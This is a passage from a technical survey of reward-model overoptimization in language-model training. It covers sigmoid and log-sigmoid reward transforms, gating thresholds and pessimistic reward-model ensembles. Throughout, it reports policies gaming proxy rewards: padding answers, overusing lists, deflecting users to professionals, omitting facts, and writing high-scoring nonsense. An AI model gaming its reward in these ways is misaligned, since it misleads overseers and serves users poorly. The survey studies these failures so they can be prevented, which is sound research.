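Comparing this with the formula for the best policy shows that the reward has to be the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. They count a response as good if a labeler would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that probability is σ( r − r_ref ), where r_ref is the reference response's score, so the reward becomes

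u = log σ( r − r_ref ).

Far below the reference score, u rises almost point for point with r. Above it, u flattens out and never exceeds zero. If two responses would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, training on the raw reward with β = 1 multiplies the second one's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid reward multiplies it by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

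They recommend setting r_ref at a score that the reference policy can reach but usually doesn't, and found that the 85th percentile of its scores is a good default. In the worked example, that percentile is 7, and the best policy gives 12% hacks, 71% good answers and 17% mediocre ones. With r_ref = 5, it gives 3% hacks, 41% good answers and 56% mediocre ones. Raising r_ref makes the policy improve more but also brings back hacks. If r_ref is far above every score, the curve is a straight line over the whole range, equivalent to the raw reward minus a constant, and hacks return to 73%.

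Wang and colleagues do not cite strategic classification. Their reference score marks where a response is good enough that further points should count for little, so its role differs from that of a raised cutoff.

They trained small reward models of 220 million parameters on Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, about 43,000 of each. They used half of each set to train the reward model and half to train the policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For helpfulness, they estimated the 85th percentile from 64 sampled responses per prompt. For harmlessness, they used canned refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. They trained policies with a range of KL penalties and compared them using a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model as judges.

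At every KL divergence and under both judges, policies trained on the log-sigmoid reward won more often than those trained on the raw reward. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparison data as the proxies and may share some of their errors, so it matters that the second judge gave the same result. The log-sigmoid policies also had fewer low proxy scores and fewer extremely high ones. Policies trained on the raw reward learned shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to talk to a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Both were much less common in policies trained on the log-sigmoid reward.

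The curve needs a sensible reference score. When Wang and colleagues replaced r_ref with zero for every prompt, performance was worse than with the raw reward. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so a fixed reference can be far too high for one prompt and far too low for another.

Log-sigmoid rewards for several goals can also be combined by adding them. If judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response, the sum is the log probability that the response is good in both respects. A response that beats the reference 90% of the time on each measure has the same total raw score as one that does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other, but the summed log-sigmoid reward implies that the balanced response is 1.8 times as likely to be good in both respects. In experiments with both goals, this sum did better than the best weighted average of raw scores,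 both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 responses. The best-of-n gain must come from the way the goals combine, because applying an increasing transformation to a single reward leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so best-of-n returns the same answer.

### Ceilings and sigmoid rewards

The log-sigmoid reward is bounded above but not below. Fu and colleagues bound the reward on both sides by using σ( r − r_ref ) itself, averaged over several responses from the reference policy. This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the policy's response beats a reference response, so it always lies between 0 and 1. They call the method Preference as Reward.

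They first tried simply capping r at a fixed number. Lower caps limited the proxy reward and improved the policy's win rate, as judged by the model DeepSeek-V3. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 33,000 examples with several versions of the reward and compared the results with the reference policy. The table shows the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the overall score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations.

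| Reward in training | Win rate against reference policy | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw proxy score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, the policy trained on the raw score strung technical and cosmic vocabulary into nonsense. Another model trained on raw scores was asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas. It praised Caribbean beaches at length and gave no prices.

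Clipping failed even though it bounds the reward, probably because the ceiling depended on the running mean. That meant the ceiling rose with the policy's scores, and the policy could always gain by scoring higher. The log-sigmoid reward did much worse for Fu and colleagues than for Wang and colleagues. The KL penalty may explain part of the difference, since Fu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.005, about a quarter of the weakest that Wang and colleagues tried for helpfulness with this reward.

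During a second pass through the data, the policy trained on sigmoid rewards kept its high win rate, while the one trained on rescaled rewards declined. Results on other models and training algorithms were mixed. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model both collapsed when trained on the raw reward but remained stable on the sigmoid reward. The proxy reward fell along with the win rate during the collapse, so this part of the failure was due to unstable training rather than overoptimization. PPO relies on a second network that learns to predict rewards, and very large rewards are harder to predict.

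GRPO, an algorithm without that second network, gives a cleaner test. On the Llama model, the win rate with the raw reward fell from about 68% to 52% while the proxy reward kept rising. With the sigmoid reward, the win rate ended near 62%. Direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, reached about 74%. On a Qwen model, the raw reward ended slightly ahead of the sigmoid, at 84% against 81%.

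Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little for the win rate of the best checkpoint. It mainly lengthens the period in which stopping training gives a good policy. This is because the sigmoid flattens but never becomes completely flat, so a higher proxy score always earns slightly more reward. Against a reference response scoring 5, a hack in the worked example earns 0.98 and a good answer 0.88. With a KL coefficient of 0.005, that difference is enough to make the theoretically best policy consist almost entirely of hacks. The sigmoid weakens the incentive to move from good answers to hacks, so training takes longer to reach that policy, but removing the incentive requires a true cap or gate.

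*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) takes its reward curve from economics, where each further unit of a good usually adds less to a person's welfare. Below a threshold τ, each lost point lowers the reward by more than before. Above it, the reward is log(r − τ + 1), which grows ever more slowly but has no ceiling. The researchers applied this curve to the harmlessness score of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and left the helpfulness score unchanged. With a larger Gemma model as the judge, the resulting policy won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that were not ties, and 52% of those for helpfulness.

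The flattening contributed little to this result. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed it and kept the steeper penalty below the threshold, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly. When they removed the penalty and kept the flattening, helpfulness dropped sharply because the policy began to evade questions. With two competing goals, then, penalizing bad responses more steeply mattered more than limiting the reward for good ones.

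Reward models used to train models to reason may score every step of a solution, which lets a policy collect points by adding steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one method that caps the reward for each step and another that bounds the change between neighboring steps. Both are meant to stop models from repeating themselves or padding their solutions.

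A bounded reward can still favor the wrong behavior. Some developers score responses with a rubric, a list of criteria that a verifier model checks one by one. Once a response meets a criterion, that criterion can add nothing more to its score, so a rubric works much like a set of thresholds. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a medical experiment in which judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Equally capable judges who compared the answers without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. The verifier had applied the criteria well, but the criteria rewarded complete coverage more than they penalized wordiness, factual drift and irrelevance.

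### A threshold derived from a Stackelberg game

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* studies how to choose a reward between 0 and B so that the resulting policy serves the user best. The best reward can differ from the user's own preferences. Suppose a model gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values these answers at 1 and 2. With β = 1, using those values as the reward raises the share of neutral answers to only 23%, while rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%.

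The paper proves that the best reward is always a gate, which gives the full reward B to every response above a threshold value and nothing to every response below it. Raising the reward for one response shifts probability toward it from all the others, which helps the user if the response is better than the policy's current average and hurts if it is worse. The threshold must therefore equal the average value that the policy achieves once it has adapted to that threshold. The designer can find it by sampling responses from the reference policy and searching for the one number that satisfies this condition.

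As in the spam model of Hardt and colleagues, the designer chooses only one number, the threshold. But the designer raises the reward threshold because a better policy has a higher average reward, not to cancel gaming as with the classifier.

The theorem assumes the user's true values are known, but in practice a developer has to use the proxy score instead. In the worked example, as long as B is below about 2.2, the optimal threshold lies between 5 and 7, good answers pass, and hacks stay under 5%. With a larger B, the average proxy score rises above 7 and the threshold rises with it, so good answers no longer qualify and the share of hacks jumps to about 45%. A threshold that is optimal for the proxy can therefore reward only the proxy's errors. The bound B, which the paper includes to limit reward hacking, has to be small enough to prevent this.

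The experiments used a softened gate, B · σ( α(r − m) ), where m is the threshold and α sets the steepness. The reward guided the choice of words as a fixed model wrote its answer, so the policy needed no training. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and prompts from Reddit, the average proxy score was 2.95 without guidance, 3.26 with the raw reward, 3.29 with a plain cap and 3.40 with the softened gate. With a second guidance method, the cap scored 2.96, below the raw reward's 3.10, while the softened gate scored 3.37. A cap gives all responses above the ceiling the same reward, and the paper attributes the poor result to this loss of information.

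These scores come from the same reward model that guided the answers, so they can't rule out overoptimization. A separate test used GPT-4 as the judge. Stronger guidance by the raw reward raised proxy scores, but GPT-4 rated the resulting answers at least as good as the unguided model's less than 40% of the time. Tight caps lowered the proxy score and improved GPT-4's ratings, and with a cap of 2 no reward hacking appeared even under strong guidance. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 rated answers from the softened gate at least as good as those from the raw reward in 67% of cases on average. That figure counts ties in the gate's favor, so two equally good methods would also score above 50%.

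The paper also reports scores from reward models that had not guided the answers. The softened gate raised the average score from 3.20 to 3.40 in one pairing and from −0.97 to −0.66 in another. In a third, it rose only from −4.58 to −4.52. The two reward models in that third pairing often disagreed, and picked the same response as best out of ten for a prompt only 20% of the time. A developer who had both models could treat such disagreement as a sign that a high score may be wrong.

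## Pessimistic ensembles in the experiments of Coste and colleagues

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can score the same response very differently. A developer can use this disagreement by training several models, called an ensemble, and giving a high reward only to responses that all or most of them rate highly. Coste and colleagues ran the first experiments that used ensembles to reduce overoptimization in language models. They compared three ways of combining the scores, two of which are deliberately pessimistic.

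### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose k reward models score a response. The combined reward can be

- the mean of the k scores
- the worst case, meaning the lowest of the k scores
- the uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus λ times the variance.

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how much weight disagreement gets. The example below applies the rules to two responses scored by five models, with λ = 0.5.

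| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, −3 | 2.6 | −3 | −1.32 |

B has the higher mean, but the weighted rule subtracts 3.92 points for its variance of 7.84, and A scores higher under both pessimistic rules. A is the right choice if the fifth model detected a flaw that the other four missed. If the fifth model is wrong, the pessimistic rules have rejected a better answer.

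A hack may also fool only one model. Let response C have the same scores as A, except that the first model gives it 9. Its mean is 3.4, so a policy trained on the mean will learn to produce C. Its lowest score is still 1.9, so the worst-case rule rates C the same as A. This rule works as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. The weighted rule gives C only −0.52, although no model scored C below A, because it penalizes disagreement in either direction.

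Both pessimistic rules need scores that are comparable across models. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so one model's scores could all be ten points lower than the others'. The lowest score would then always come from that model, and the other four would have no influence. The mean doesn't have this problem, since adding a constant to one model's scores shifts every response's mean equally. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) put all scores on a common scale before combining them.

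### The experiment

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design described earlier, with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and comparisons on 46,000 prompts. They ran the experiment with clean labels and again with a quarter of the labels flipped. In each case they trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which determined the initial weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Most experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters, and others used 7 million or 1.3 billion.

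A developer could not have relied on validation loss to pick the best of the five models in advance and use it instead of the ensemble. In one best-of-n test, the model with the worst loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did.

With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 responses, all three rules beat the average result of the five models used individually. The final gold reward was about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. None of the rules led to overoptimization with clean labels. With noisy labels, optimizing the mean eventually lowered the gold reward, but optimizing either of the two pessimistic rules did not.

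A percentage gain is hard to interpret when the score has no natural zero. Win rates, which show how often an ensemble's final answer had a higher gold score than a single model's, are easier to interpret. These are the win rates with noisy labels.

| Optimization and size of each reward model | Mean | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-12,500, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-12,500, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
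| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n sampling, most of the benefit came from using several models at all. Pessimism made more difference in reinforcement learning.

A KL penalty was still necessary with pessimistic ensembles. Without one, reinforcement learning on either pessimistic reward still overoptimized, though less than on a single model's reward. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 prevented this with no notable loss in gold reward. Preventing overoptimization with a single reward model took a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold reward. When labels were noisy, the ensemble mean did best with a coefficient of 0.1.

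Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the models disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the weighted reward with λ = 0.1. This suggests that a policy trained on the mean increasingly produces responses that some of the models overrate, and that the variance penalty largely prevents this.

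The results held when 35% of the labels were flipped, and when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. Most reasonable values of λ worked. Four models did noticeably better than three, while a fifth usually added little.

The sample answers are less impressive than the curves. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model named the right one, then kept repeating that it was a major hub. The policy trained on the weighted reward repeated itself much less, but it placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. Pessimism can only lower the reward for errors that at least one model in the ensemble penalizes.

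### How much averaging can do

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an argument for averaging the reward models. They prove that, under mild assumptions, training a policy on the average of n reward models approaches the result of training it on the gold reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the gap takes four times as many models. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between models, and Afrin and Shihab prove that errors shared by all the models can't be detected from their scores alone.

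*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows that averaging rewards can fail even when the evaluators are quite different models. In the experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on grade-school math problems. Its reward was the average log probability of a "Yes" verdict from four evaluators: the model itself and three frozen models from other developers. Accuracy rose at first but declined with longer training, while the average reward kept climbing.

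### One formula for all three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive the three rules from a single formula. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p over its possible values. For an ensemble, p gives each model's score equal probability. They then imagine an adversary who replaces p with another distribution Q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but who pays β times the KL divergence between them. The reward used in training is the lowest total the adversary can reach,

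min over Q of E_Q[ r ] + β · KL( Q ‖ p ).

The solution closely resembles the derivation of the best policy under a KL penalty. Let Q* be p reweighted by exp(−r/β), so that low rewards become more likely. Writing out the definition of the KL divergence shows that

E_Q[ r ] + β · KL( Q ‖ p ) = β · KL( Q ‖ Q* ) − β log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ].

Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and it is smallest, at zero, when Q equals Q*. The pessimistic reward is therefore

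−β log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ].

A very large β keeps the adversary from changing p, so the formula gives the mean. When β is close to zero, the formula gives the worst case, because the adversary can move all the probability to the lowest score. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula equals μ − σ²/(2β), which is the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β).

B's five scores show how well the weighted rule approximates the formula.

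| β | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 2.15 | 2.21 |
| 1 | −1.39 | −1.32 |
| 0.1 | −2.84 | −36.6 |

A's reward stays between 1.98 and 2.00, so the exact formula favors A once β is below about 7.7. In the last row, the weighted rule gives B a reward far below the lowest score from any model, and there is no basis for this in the ensemble's scores. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the weighted rule for small ensembles. With a small β, a single low score dominates the exact formula, and a few models are not enough to estimate the shape of the distribution. Even the variance has a relative error of about 71% when estimated from five models.

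Taking the mean assumes that disagreement among the models is not a risk worth guarding against. The worst-case rule assumes that the lowest score may be right, no matter how many models give a higher one. The weighted rule assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed, which B's are not.

The pessimism comes from the adversary, not from uncertainty alone. The same paper derives an optimistic formula, β log E[ exp(r/β) ], by averaging over the uncertainty without an adversary. With β = 1, this formula gives B a reward of 3.78, above the mean of 2.6. The case for pessimism is that optimization finds responses whose scores are too high, so a surprisingly high score is more likely to be an error.

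For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty in training, though they note that the two need not match. If the two were equal in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, a KL coefficient of 0.01 would require λ = 50, a hundred times the 0.5 used for their reported win rates. The exact formula would then be almost identical to the worst-case rule, since with five models and β = 0.01 it exceeds the lowest score by at most 0.016. The weighted rule that worked in practice was thus far less pessimistic than the exact formula would be with β = 0.01. Hahami and colleagues ran no training experiments that could show whether more pessimism would have helped.

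### A threshold raised response by response

Neither paper mentions strategic classification, but the weighted rule can be read as a raised threshold. Suppose a developer accepts only responses with a combined reward of at least 1.5. Under the weighted rule, a response passes if

mean ≥ 1.5 + λ · variance.

With λ = 0.5, A needs a mean of just over 1.5, while B needs 5.42. The employer in the earlier example raised the cutoff by the same 10 points for every candidate, but the developer raises it more for responses on which the models disagree, because those responses' scores are more likely to be too high. The deduction can change the policy only because it varies between responses.

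The employer calculated her 10 points from the known price of coaching, but the developer is only guessing how far a response is overrated. If all the models overrate it equally, the variance is zero and the threshold doesn't rise. The threshold also rises for a good response when the models disagree about it, and its score can't be raised to compensate, whereas a qualified candidate could buy coaching.

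The worst-case rule is closer to Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's remedy for unknown gaming costs, which was to minimize the error under the worst of several plausible cost functions. But they choose one worst cost function for the whole population, while the worst-case rule takes the lowest score separately for each response, which is more cautious. Suppose two models give one response 4 and 0, a second 0 and 4, and a third 1.9 and 1.9. A policy that alternates between the first two averages 2 under either model, so it beats the third whichever model is right. But under the worst-case rule the first two each get a reward of 0, so the third gets the highest reward.

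### Drawing a model at random

Geary and Gouk draw a new classifier for each subject, so that nobody knows which one to game. A developer could similarly draw one of the five reward models each time the policy produces a response. B would then receive 4 four times out of five and −3 the rest of the time, which averages 2.6. In symbols, with i the model drawn,

E_i E_π[ Rᵢ(x, y) ] = E_π[ (R₁(x, y) + … + R_k(x, y)) / k ].

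Random drawing leads to the same best policy as the mean, because reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward and the KL penalty is the same in both cases. The random draws only make the training signal noisier. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which treats the true reward function as uncertain, notes more generally that planning for the expected reward is equivalent to planning with the mean reward and so ignores the uncertainty. It recommends a risk-averse method, such as planning for the worst case.

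Randomness can still help a classifier, as in Braverman and Garg's coin-toss example, because a deterministic classifier can only accept or reject. A reward can take any value in between, so a random draw gives the developer no benefit that averaging would not.

The timing of the draw also matters. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes rules whose random draw the subject sees before responding from those whose draw stays hidden. If a developer draws one reward model before training and keeps it, the policy adapts to that model and can exploit its errors. The expected result is the single-model baseline of Coste and colleagues, which averages the results of using each of the five models alone. Best-of-n sampling has the same weakness if one randomly drawn model ranks all the responses to a prompt, because an error in that model alone can make a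 bad response win.

### Sharing one model between the members

Five separate reward models take five times as much memory as one, both in training and whenever the policy needs a reward. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares an ensemble of separate models with two designs that use less memory. A reward model consists of a large language model with M parameters and a final layer, or head, with L parameters. The head turns the language model's output into a score.

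| Design | Parameters for k members |
|---|---|
| Separate reward models | k(M + L) |
| One shared language model with k heads | M + kL |
| One shared language model with k heads and k LoRA adapters | M + kL + kA |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a model's weights fixed and learns a small correction to them, the adapter, whose size is A in the table. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. A rank-8 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix requires training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Adapters let the ensemble members differ inside the language model as well as in their heads.

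Zhang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with three members in each ensemble, and averaged the members' scores. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with those of a GPT-3 baseline. All three ensemble designs had higher win rates than a single reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the LoRA ensemble and the separate models did best. The separate models needed too much memory for reinforcement learning, where the LoRA ensemble did better than the shared model with several heads. On MT-Bench, the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 and the shared model with heads scored 4.20, a gap not much larger than the margins of 0.12 and 0.10. Training adapters alone did not turn a language model into a good reward model, so the researchers first trained all of the shared model's weights on part of the data.

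They also tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean and found no significant difference. This may be because they optimized less. Their largest best-of-n test used 200 responses, a divergence of at most 4.3 nats, compared with 8.4 for Coste and colleagues.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, suspected that the members of an ordinary LoRA ensemble were too alike, so they added a term to the training loss that pushes the adapters apart. In a summarization task with a separate gold model, a policy trained on the mean of five such members still overoptimized significantly. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation as a penalty eliminated the overoptimization in an experiment with four random seeds. It also lowered the proxy reward, and Zhai and colleagues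 suggest that the penalty may discourage unusual responses, whether good or bad.

Diversifying the adapters made their disagreement more informative. In the ordinary LoRA ensemble, disagreement rose quickly early in training, which made it hard to tell good responses from the overoptimized ones that came later. In the diversified ensemble, it rose gradually as the policy moved away from the reference policy. The full method also beat standard RLHF on a question-answering task, but the gold model used for evaluation had only 3 billion parameters, while the reward models had 7 billion.

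Ensemble members may need only separate heads if the language model they share is trained along with them. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) gave one 1.3-billion-parameter model three heads and used the lowest of their scores. Judged by a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, a policy trained on a single reward model overoptimized, while policies trained on the three heads and on an ensemble of three separate models reached similar gold rewards. The shared model needed one pass through the comparison data, whereas each separate model was given three passes. Ahmed and colleagues chose three members because, they said, earlier work had found no gain from a fourth or fifth, but Coste and colleagues had reported a noticeable gain from a fourth.

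Heads are so small that a developer can use many of them. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) adds a random network to each head to keep the heads diverse, and tests ensembles of different sizes by best-of-16 sampling on four benchmarks. Average accuracy was 56.05% with 10 heads, 56.50% with 20 and 56.57% with 100, so using more than 20 added little. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, includes ensembles of small multilayer heads as well as LoRA ensembles.

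Reward heads that share a frozen language model can still disagree substantially. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, froze everything except its head, and added nine more heads. Together, the ten heads had only 20,480 trainable parameters. On each of four test sets, the median variance across heads of the preferred response's score was above 3. The score differences between preferred and rejected responses also varied, so the heads differed by more than a constant offset.

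Banerjee and Gopalan made the KL penalty heavier for responses on which the heads disagreed, instead of deducting the variance from the reward. In strategic classification terms, this raises the cost of moving to those responses and leaves the threshold unchanged. They trained 40 small GPT-2 policies this way and compared them with policies trained by ordinary PPO, scoring both sets with a larger reward model.

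| Policies | Mean reward | Variance between policies |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| KL penalty weighted by disagreement | 0.22 | 0.012 |

The weighted penalty made the results more predictable but lost most of the improvement. Banerjee and Gopalan prove that a simplified version of their method is less likely than the ordinary one to end up below the reference policy. The experiment does not clearly show this. If the rewards were normally distributed, about 39% of the policies with the weighted penalty would score below the reference mean of 0.19, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. The weighted penalty is better at avoiding very bad results, since only 2% of its policies would score below zero, compared with 8% of the ordinary ones.

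Averaging the members' weights into a single model would take even less compute, but it would leave no disagreement to measure. Members that share a language model also share whatever that model failed to learn. Separate models that start from the same pretrained weights have this problem too, and *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found several reward hacks that ensembles did not prevent.

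## Errors that every ensemble member shares

Coste and colleagues took their labels from a gold model, and their reward models all started from the same pretrained language model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google used human judgments instead and also varied the pretraining, the stage in which a model learns language from a large body of text. They found that ensembles helped, especially when the members had different pretraining, but did not prevent several hacks that every member rewarded.

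### Twenty-five reward models for each task

The researchers pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Each model's random seed determined its initial weights and which part of the text it saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A pretraining ensemble has five reward models with different pretraining seeds. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble share one pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning seeds.

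The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a dialogue, and summarizing news articles accurately. For the first two, the reward models learned from human comparisons. For the third, they learned to predict whether one text follows from another, so they scored only factual consistency.

The 25 largest models were almost equally accurate on held-out Reddit comparisons, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one on only 43% of prompts if they shared their pretraining and 26% if they did not.

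Best-of-64 selection improved the summaries by 2.21 points when they were scored by the same model that selected them. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by other models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 points when scored by models with different pretraining. Scoring with the same-pretraining models therefore revealed less than half as much exaggeration as scoring with the differently pretrained ones (0.25 versus 0.53 points). The true exaggeration may be larger, since differently pretrained models can also make the same mistakes.

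### A common scale for every prompt

The minimum and the median need comparable scores, but each model's zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. If one of three models scores everything on a prompt 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, the median is the third model's score. On the next prompt, the median may be a different model's score. As Afrin and Shihab point out, putting each model's scores on a common scale overall does not remove offsets that vary by prompt.

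Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty to the training loss for each comparison:

0.01 · ( r(x, preferred) + r(x, rejected) )².

The penalty is smallest when the two scores add up to zero, which gives all the models roughly the same zero point. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a similar term so that the variance between reward heads reflects uncertainty and not arbitrary offsets.

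### What the ensembles gained

The main judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data. The table shows how often it scored the selected response higher than one from the reference policy. The ensembles used the mean of their members' scores, and best-of-n sampling used 64 summaries or 32 answers.

| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
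|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpful answers, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Model size mattered at least as much as ensembling. One 770-million-parameter model did better than an ensemble of five differently pretrained 220-million-parameter models, even though the ensemble had more parameters in total. A developer who can run only a limited number of parameters may do as well with one larger reward model as with an ensemble.

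Pessimistic aggregation added little. For the largest pretraining ensemble on Reddit summaries, the win rate was 90.0% with the mean, 89.5% with the mean minus one standard deviation, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the minimum. The pessimistic rules did slightly better only with smaller models on this task. Coste and colleagues had found a larger benefit from pessimism, but they optimized much harder than best-of-64, which reaches at most 3.2 nats of divergence.

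Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further and exposed more hacking. The next table shows the T5 judge's average reward for Reddit summaries as the researchers weakened the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01. A fall means the extra optimization made the summaries worse.

| Reward used in training | 220 million | 770 million |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.46 to −1.78 | 1.51 to 1.43 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | −0.46 to −1.31 | 1.66 to 1.56 |
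| Pretraining ensemble, mean | −0.34 to −0.82 | 1.85 to 2.04 |

Varied pretraining prevented the decline at 770 million parameters but only reduced it at 220 million. Subtracting the standard deviation did not reliably help either. With the weaker penalty and the smallest models, it raised the fine-tuning ensemble's result from −1.31 to −1.19 but lowered the pretraining ensemble's from −0.82 to −0.96.

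With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the T5 judge's scores showed no decline in summary quality. But this judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models and could share their errors, so the researchers also used a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on those comparisons. PaLM 2 also rated ensembles above single models, but in reinforcement learning its ratings showed more hacking than the T5 judge's did, with win rates that fell as the policy moved further from the reference. An evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble can evidently miss the same hacks.

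### Hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways that the trained policies' output differed sharply from both the reference policy's output and the training data. They found five such differences in policies trained on the mean of a pretraining ensemble.

In the helpfulness task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparison data, so the labels did not obviously favor lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. Labelers had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences.

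News summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with fewer specific claims has fewer chances to contradict the article, and a reward for factual consistency alone does not penalize omissions. Ensembles helped only slightly on this task, and varying the pretraining across their members made little difference.

The researchers conclude that every ensemble member rewarded these hacks. The evidence is weaker for lists than for shortened news summaries, because only three of the five members, when used alone, led to about 50% lists. The analysis covered only policies trained on the mean of the members' scores, so it does not show whether using the minimum would have limited the lists.

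### Why disagreement is low where it is needed

Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it for examples far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move a policy into a region where every reward model makes the same extrapolation error.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that labelers preferred slightly longer summaries and that three reward models learned to add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every 100 extra characters. If true quality stops improving after 50 characters, all three badly overrate a summary with 1,000 extra characters, giving it 9, 10 and 11 points for its length. Even the minimum is large and keeps rising with length. With λ = 0.5, the uncertainty-weighted reward stops rising only at 15,000 extra characters. The models' disagreement grows too slowly with length for the penalty to correct the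 error they share, which is rewarding extra length that doesn't improve quality.

Afrin and Shihab describe the same problem algebraically. Write each member's error as c + u, where c is common to all J members and u is specific to one. If these parts are independent, then

- variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

Adding members reduces the contribution of the individual errors, u, but not that of the shared error, c, which also has no effect on disagreement. Scores alone can't reveal a shared error, because if a response's true quality were higher by some amount and every member's error were lower by the same amount, all the scores would be unchanged. A unanimous high score could therefore come from either an excellent response or a mistake that every member makes.

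If the members' errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging J of them reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many independent ones would:

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

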